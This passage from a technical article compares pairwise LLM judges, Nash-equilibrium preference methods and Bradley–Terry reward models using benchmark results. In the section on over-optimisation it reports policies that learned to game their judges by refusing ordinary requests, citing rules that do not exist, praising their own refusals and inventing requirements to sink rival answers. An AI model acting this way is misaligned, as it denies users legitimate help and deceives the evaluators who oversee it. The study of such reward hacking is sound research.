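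Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 10.8% for the smaller version of Llama 3 and 7.6% for the larger one on UltraFeedback. When the judges considered only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%.

Order bias explains some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues found more cycles among instructions where swapping the responses changed at least one verdict. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17–44% fewer inconsistencies than choosing one order at random. Averaging didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences became close to even once the order bias cancelled out. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders, so order bias isn't the only cause.

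The usual remedies have mixed effects on cycles. Giving the judge a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced order bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties made both worse. A developer who tests only for order bias could therefore choose a prompt that produces more cycles.

Cycles can also arise when the alternatives are nearly equal, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are common in such cases. These cycles do little harm if the judge's probabilities are close to one half, because choosing any of the responses would be reasonable. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same comparison turns each small preference into a certain win, so the cycle looks as strong as one made of strong preferences.

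A cycle can also arise from combining several criteria. If the rankings of three responses by accuracy, clarity and brevity differ in the same way as the three annotators' rankings, a judge that picks whichever response wins on more criteria will have cyclic preferences. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to psychology research from 1969. It finds that asking an LLM judge about each criterion separately reduces cycles but doesn't eliminate them.

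The PROSPER training method keeps the judge's criteria separate. For each prompt, it estimates which criterion the current policy does worst on and trains the policy to improve on that one. It gives more weight to comparisons with the reference policy's strongest responses, which are the ones the current policy beats least often. The aim is a policy that does well against similar policies whichever criterion the judge applies. In experiments, PROSPER did better than the baselines on both instruction following and general chat. However, it uses estimated win rates and a separate judgment for each criterion, so it loses much of the simplicity of training on a single winner.

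The measured cycles come from language models, so they don't show that people's preferences are cyclic. A group of people can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent, but a single judge's cycles come from position bias, uncertainty or a shift between criteria. A developer can test a cycle by repeating the queries in both orders and then showing the same pairs to people. A cycle that disappears when the order changes is an error, but if people reproduce it, the developer has a reason to use a method that looks for a Nash policy, since a reward model can't represent the cycle.

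### Training for a long time against one judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still have a weakness that few of them exploit. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that makes the judge prefer it to ordinary responses 95% of the time, whatever their quality. A test on 1,000 random pairs would include about two such responses, so the judge's measured accuracy would barely fall. Training finds such weaknesses because it rewards whatever the judge prefers.

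The trick's expected win rate is always 0.45 higher than an ordinary response's, so with η = 0.2 and no reference term, each exact update multiplies the trick's odds by e^(0.45/0.2), or about 9.5. Its share of responses grows from 0.1% to 0.9%, 8%, 46% and 89% over four rounds.

A KL penalty limits this growth. In the penalised game, the Nash policy would use the trick in about 8% of responses with β = 0.1, but in 89% with β = 0.05. However, the penalty applies to real improvements as well as tricks, so a β large enough to suppress a trick also suppresses real improvements.

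Liu and colleagues studied this kind of over-optimisation by using a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true preferences. This "gold-standard" judge labelled the data used to train smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for training policies. The gold-standard judge also evaluated the finished policies. Most experiments used judges that scored one response at a time.

When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, most policies eventually earned the highest possible reward from them, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor detailed grading criteria from the gold-standard judge solved the problem.

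Policies trained with judges that had learned to reason from the gold-standard judge's reasoning kept improving according to both the training judge and the gold-standard judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to deceive by refusing ordinary requests, claiming that a rule forbade an answer, and adding text that praised the refusal. The trick worked on the training judge, the gold-standard judge and, in a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1.

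Pairwise judging didn't stop policies from exploiting judges. A judge that compared responses without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of pairs, but the policy trained with it soon exploited its errors. A judge that reasoned agreed on 94.8%, but the policy trained with it did well on the benchmarks by deceiving the judges there. It invented, for example, extra requirements that its own response met, so that the judge would mark down the rival response for missing them.

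A common precaution is to evaluate the policy with a judge that played no part in training, and to stop training when that judge's verdicts on the policy get worse. This would have caught the problem with the judges that didn't reason, but not the deceptive policies, because their tricks also worked on the second judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still missed it. They discovered the deception only by reading the responses themselves.

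## Oracles and reward models compared by experiment

Studies of pairwise oracles often change both the source of the labels and the loss. They replace a reward model with a comparison model or an LLM judge, and a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model with a new one. If the policy improves, either change could be the cause. Training with each of the four combinations of label source and loss can separate their effects.

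### Accuracy on the same training data

A fair test of accuracy requires training a reward model and a comparison model from the same base model on the same preference pairs. Ye and colleagues did this in 2024 with two base models. The comparison model did better on RewardBench both times, according to Zhang and colleagues' ONPO paper. Dong and colleagues, whose models labelled the data in the INPO experiments, found the same that year.

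The shared data matters because reward models trained on different datasets vary a lot in accuracy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, all built on the same frozen Llama 3.1 model. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback. An eight-point gap between two published models could therefore come entirely from their data.

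Even a fair win on RewardBench is weak evidence about the Bradley–Terry assumption. The benchmark consists of separate pairs, each with one response marked as correct, so some set of rewards could rank every pair correctly. The comparison model's advantage there comes from judging single pairs better, perhaps because it can check one response against the other, and not from its ability to represent cycles.

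Written reasoning may matter more to a judge's accuracy than reading both responses together. In the IRPM experiments, reasoning judges were more accurate on average than a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same human preferences, whether the judges compared the responses or scored them separately.

### INPO's benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of labels with iterative DPO and with INPO. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. In each of three training rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set. The reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed one preference pair, while the comparison model chose a pair through the knockout tournament.

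The experiments evaluated the policies on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers and corrects for length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical problems with those of an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4 Turbo judged both comparisons. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
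|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Comparison model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Comparison model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Comparison model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns give win rates as percentages. Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO only with the comparison model, because SPPO needs a pairwise score.

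INPO, which trains only on which response won, beat SPPO, which estimates each response's win rate, by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 8.6 on Arena-Hard. The two losses also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that estimating win rates hurt SPPO.

### How much came from the labels and how much from the loss

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of each change by itself:

| Change | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
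|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-model labels, with iterative DPO | +0.2 | +5.4 | +0.07 |
| Comparison-model labels, with INPO | +5.0 | +3.1 | +0.16 |
| INPO, with reward-model labels | +9.3 | +10.5 | +0.05 |
| INPO, with comparison-model labels | +14.1 | +8.2 | +0.14 |

On average, switching to comparison-model labels added 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, while switching to INPO added 11.7 and 9.4. INPO therefore accounted for about 80% of the total gain on AlpacaEval and 70% on Arena-Hard. INPO with reward-model labels beat SPPO and iterative DPO with comparison-model labels, except on MT-Bench, where iterative DPO was 0.02 ahead.

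With reward-model labels, INPO gained 9 to 10 points over iterative DPO, which is surprising given the argument for the method. A reward model's preferences can't form a cycle, so INPO had no cycles to handle in those runs. The KL penalty explains little of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reference policy from INPO's loss, the version with reward-model labels fell by only 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on Arena-Hard.

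INPO may simply have changed the policy more. A shift of 10 in the log-odds reduces a pair's influence on the policy by only 10% under INPO with Zhang and colleagues' settings, but by 46% under DPO with β = 0.1. They didn't test this explanation.

Tuning could also account for part of INPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of η for INPO but followed the published code for iterative DPO and SPPO. SPPO, at least, seems to have been tested fairly. In a second experiment, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they measured 39.2% for SPPO on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues had reported 38.8% from the same starting model, using the much smaller PairRM as the oracle.

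The effect of the labels is also hard to isolate, because the comparison model's pairs came from the knockout, while the reward model's pairs were always its top and bottom choices. Part of the difference between the two sets of labels may come from how the pairs were selected.

### How reliable the differences are

Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. If each question were an independent win or loss, the difference between two policies would have a standard error of about 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and 3 on Arena-Hard. All four gains from INPO's loss on these benchmarks are more than 2.5 times the standard error. The gains from the labels are at most about twice the standard error, and one is close to zero. Using the same questions for every policy probably makes the comparisons more precise, but these estimates leave out any variation between training runs.

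The lead shrank in the second experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, which Zhang and colleagues suggest left less room for improvement.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.35 | 8.42 | 8.43 |

INPO's lead over iterative DPO fell to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. This experiment has no separate results for the two kinds of labels, so the evidence on labels comes from one starting model from 2024.

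A high win rate with an LLM judge also doesn't guarantee a better model. The best INPO policy scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval, above the 40.5% of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, but it scored only 37.8% on Arena-Hard, where Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%. In the second experiment, INPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 17 points but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that a program can check, from 47.6 to 42.6. Iterative DPO and SPPO also lowered the IFEval score. INPO had raised it from 35.2 to 41.6 in the first experiment, so the method doesn't always lower it.

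### Ratings, rankings and the choice of test

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare answers in pairs, which may favour policies trained on comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early study of feedback formats, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found this kind of effect. They collected ratings of single responses, from 1 to 7, and separate rankings of pairs of the same responses. They then checked whether the ratings and the ranking favoured the same response in each pair.

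| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format but not the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed in 59.4% of human comparisons and 58.0% of GPT-3.5's. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures.) Most disagreements involved a tie, often because two responses received the same rating. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

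Much of the inconsistency between human ratings and rankings could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half a point for each pair where only one side chose a tie. Ratings and rankings agree about 63% of the time by the same scoring.

The effect on evaluation is better evidence that feedback format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the rankings-trained one. When people instead rated each response separately,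 the two reward models produced nearly equal gains of 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively.

Both reward models scored one response at a time, so this advantage came from the labels rather than from reading two responses together. But the experiment had about twice as many rankings as ratings, which may have helped the model trained on rankings.

INPO's results have a similar pattern. With reward-model labels, INPO beat iterative DPO by 9 to 10 points on the two benchmarks that compare answers, but by only 0.05 on MT-Bench, which rates each answer separately. MT-Bench is also the smallest of the three, so it may just be less sensitive.

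### Later training experiments

Most later work has focused on the loss. Zhang and colleagues report that ONPO improved on the strongest competing method on AlpacaEval 2.0 by a relative 21.2% starting from Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% starting from Llama-3-8B. If the competing method won 40% of comparisons, a relative gain of 9.9% would add about 4 percentage points. These results compare methods for general preferences, so they don't show how well a reward model would have done as the oracle.

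Wu and colleagues also found that, when PairRM supplied the preferences, iterative DPO and IPO tended to do worse on other benchmarks as training raised their PairRM scores, while SPPO kept improving. The choice of loss can therefore affect how badly a policy overfits to its oracle.

The AdvGame safety experiments, which changed only the judge's format, provide stronger evidence for pairwise labels. INPO's label effects were smaller, but they came from general requests and from models that gave their preferences without written reasoning. The benefit of pairwise labels therefore probably depends on the task and the judge.

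### Selecting responses without training

Selecting one response from a group tests the labels without any training loss. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model returns the one with the highest score. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replaced the reward model with a comparison model in a method called Best-of-Nash:

1. Sample N responses from the starting policy.
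2. Ask the comparison model for the pairwise probability of every pair.
3. Find the Nash policy for a game in which players may use only these N responses.
4. Draw the final response from that policy.

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves the third step exactly. If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always chooses it. If the leading responses form a cycle, the policy chooses among them at random.

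Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a comparison model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences. Each then selected from 128 responses to each prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the selected responses with ones that people had preferred, judging each pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts counted as draws.

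| Method | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| One random response | 47.0% |
| Best-of-N with the reward model | 64.0% |
| Best-of-Nash with the comparison model | 68.0% |

Best-of-Nash gained 21 points, and reward-based selection alone gained 17. The remaining 4 points could be chance, because the main experiments used 100 prompts per dataset, which would give each win rate a standard error of about 4 points.

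Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether finding the Nash policy helps when the oracle stays the same. They compared it with choosing the Borda winner (named after an 18th-century voting method), which is the response with the highest average win rate over the other samples. Both approaches used the 8-billion-parameter RLHFlow comparison model and 64 responses per prompt.

| Method | Summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
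|---|---|---|---|
| One response from the starting model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Highest average win rate | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |

The results are close because the two methods usually choose the same response. In 73.8% of the groups of 64, the response with the highest average win rate also beat every other response. In the remaining 26.2%, it failed to beat at least one other response, but these groups don't all necessarily contain a cycle, because a different response may beat all the others. In the running example, if most samples are copies of C, B has the highest average win rate even though A beats both B and C. The share of groups with no overall winner is therefore at most 26.2%.

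Hosseini and colleagues argue that this overlap comes from the data and doesn't make the Nash calculation redundant, because choosing the response with the highest average win rate carries no guarantee when no response beats all the others. Their argument is right in theory, but the measured benefit was only 0.9 to 3.1 points. A Bradley–Terry model fit to equally frequent comparisons ranks responses by their total wins, so a reward model that fit these 64 responses perfectly would choose the same response as Best-of-Nash at least 73.8% of the time.

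A larger comparison model brought little improvement. On the summarisation task, PairRM selected responses about as well as the RLHFlow model, which has 20 times as many parameters.

Selection also did better than training in one comparison. Hosseini and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Nash-MD, which raised its win rate on HelpSteer2 from 34.2% to 41.5%. Best-of-Nash selection raised the original model's win rate to 50.5% without any training. But selection generates 64 responses and compares 2,016 pairs for every prompt, while a trained model generates one response. Selection also can't find a good response that the original model never samples.

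### What a reward model learns when its assumption fails

The Bradley–Terry loss still has a clear meaning when no set of rewards fits the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it equals a constant plus the average, over the compared pairs, of

KL(true pairwise probability ‖ predicted pairwise probability)

multiplied by a positive number. Here the KL divergence measures the gap between two probabilities of winning, instead of between two policies. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, giving most weight to the pairs that appear most often.

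Pukdee and colleagues checked this with simulated preferences among 16 items. They created one set of preferences that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and another that didn't, designed so that both had the same best-fitting rewards. These are the average errors in the predicted pairwise probabilities:

| Comparisons | Preferences that fit the model | Preferences that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
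| 2,048 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

In both cases the learned rewards moved towards the same target as the data grew. For the second set of preferences, that target gives the wrong probabilities, so part of the error would remain however much data the model received.

The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right for a dataset in which one process generates the winners and another independently generates the losers. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. If a strong model writes a response 10% of the time and a weak model writes it 2% of the time, its reward is log 5, or about 1.61. This reward indicates which model probably wrote the response, which can differ from how good the response is. Creating winners by editing the losers breaks the independence, so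 the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

### The practical case for reward models

A reward model scores each response once, so it saves the most computation over pairwise comparison when the group is large. Selecting from 128 responses takes 128 evaluations with a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 8,128.

A reward model also makes better use of limited data when the Bradley–Terry assumption is roughly true. Sixteen responses have 120 pairwise probabilities, but a reward model describes them all with 15 reward differences. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the model can predict the result for A against C. This works best when the comparisons connect all the responses. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, poorly connected data, such as data in which the losing responses were nearly always very bad, reliably led to poor accuracy.

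Hosseini and colleagues give a theoretical reason why general preferences are harder to use. A reward model can select a good response only if its scores are accurate enough on the responses that matter for finding it. Approaching a Nash policy with a comparison model also requires the model to be accurate about any rival that could beat the chosen policy.

Their bounds multiply the model's typical error by a factor that grows as the relevant responses become rarer. For a reward model, the factor is the square root of 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of writing the best response. For general preferences, it is 1/q, where q is the policy's probability of writing the rarest possible response. If p is 4% and q is 1%, the factors are 5 and 100. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption therefore makes the factor larger, but the two kinds of error have different scales, so these numbers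 don't predict which model will do better. Both factors become enormous for long texts.

Developers may also want to compare scores across prompts, for example to find the questions a policy answers badly. A Bradley–Terry reward model's scores aren't guaranteed to be comparable across prompts, because its training depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. They may still be roughly comparable in practice, since one network scores every prompt, but developers need to check.

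Training a reward model on ratings makes scores comparable across prompts, provided that annotators use the scale consistently. The scores also show when both responses are bad. If one pair of responses is rated 2 and 1 and another is rated 7 and 6, a pairwise oracle picks the first response in each pair. The ratings also show that neither response in the first pair is good, so a developer can leave that pair out of training or collect better responses to the prompt.
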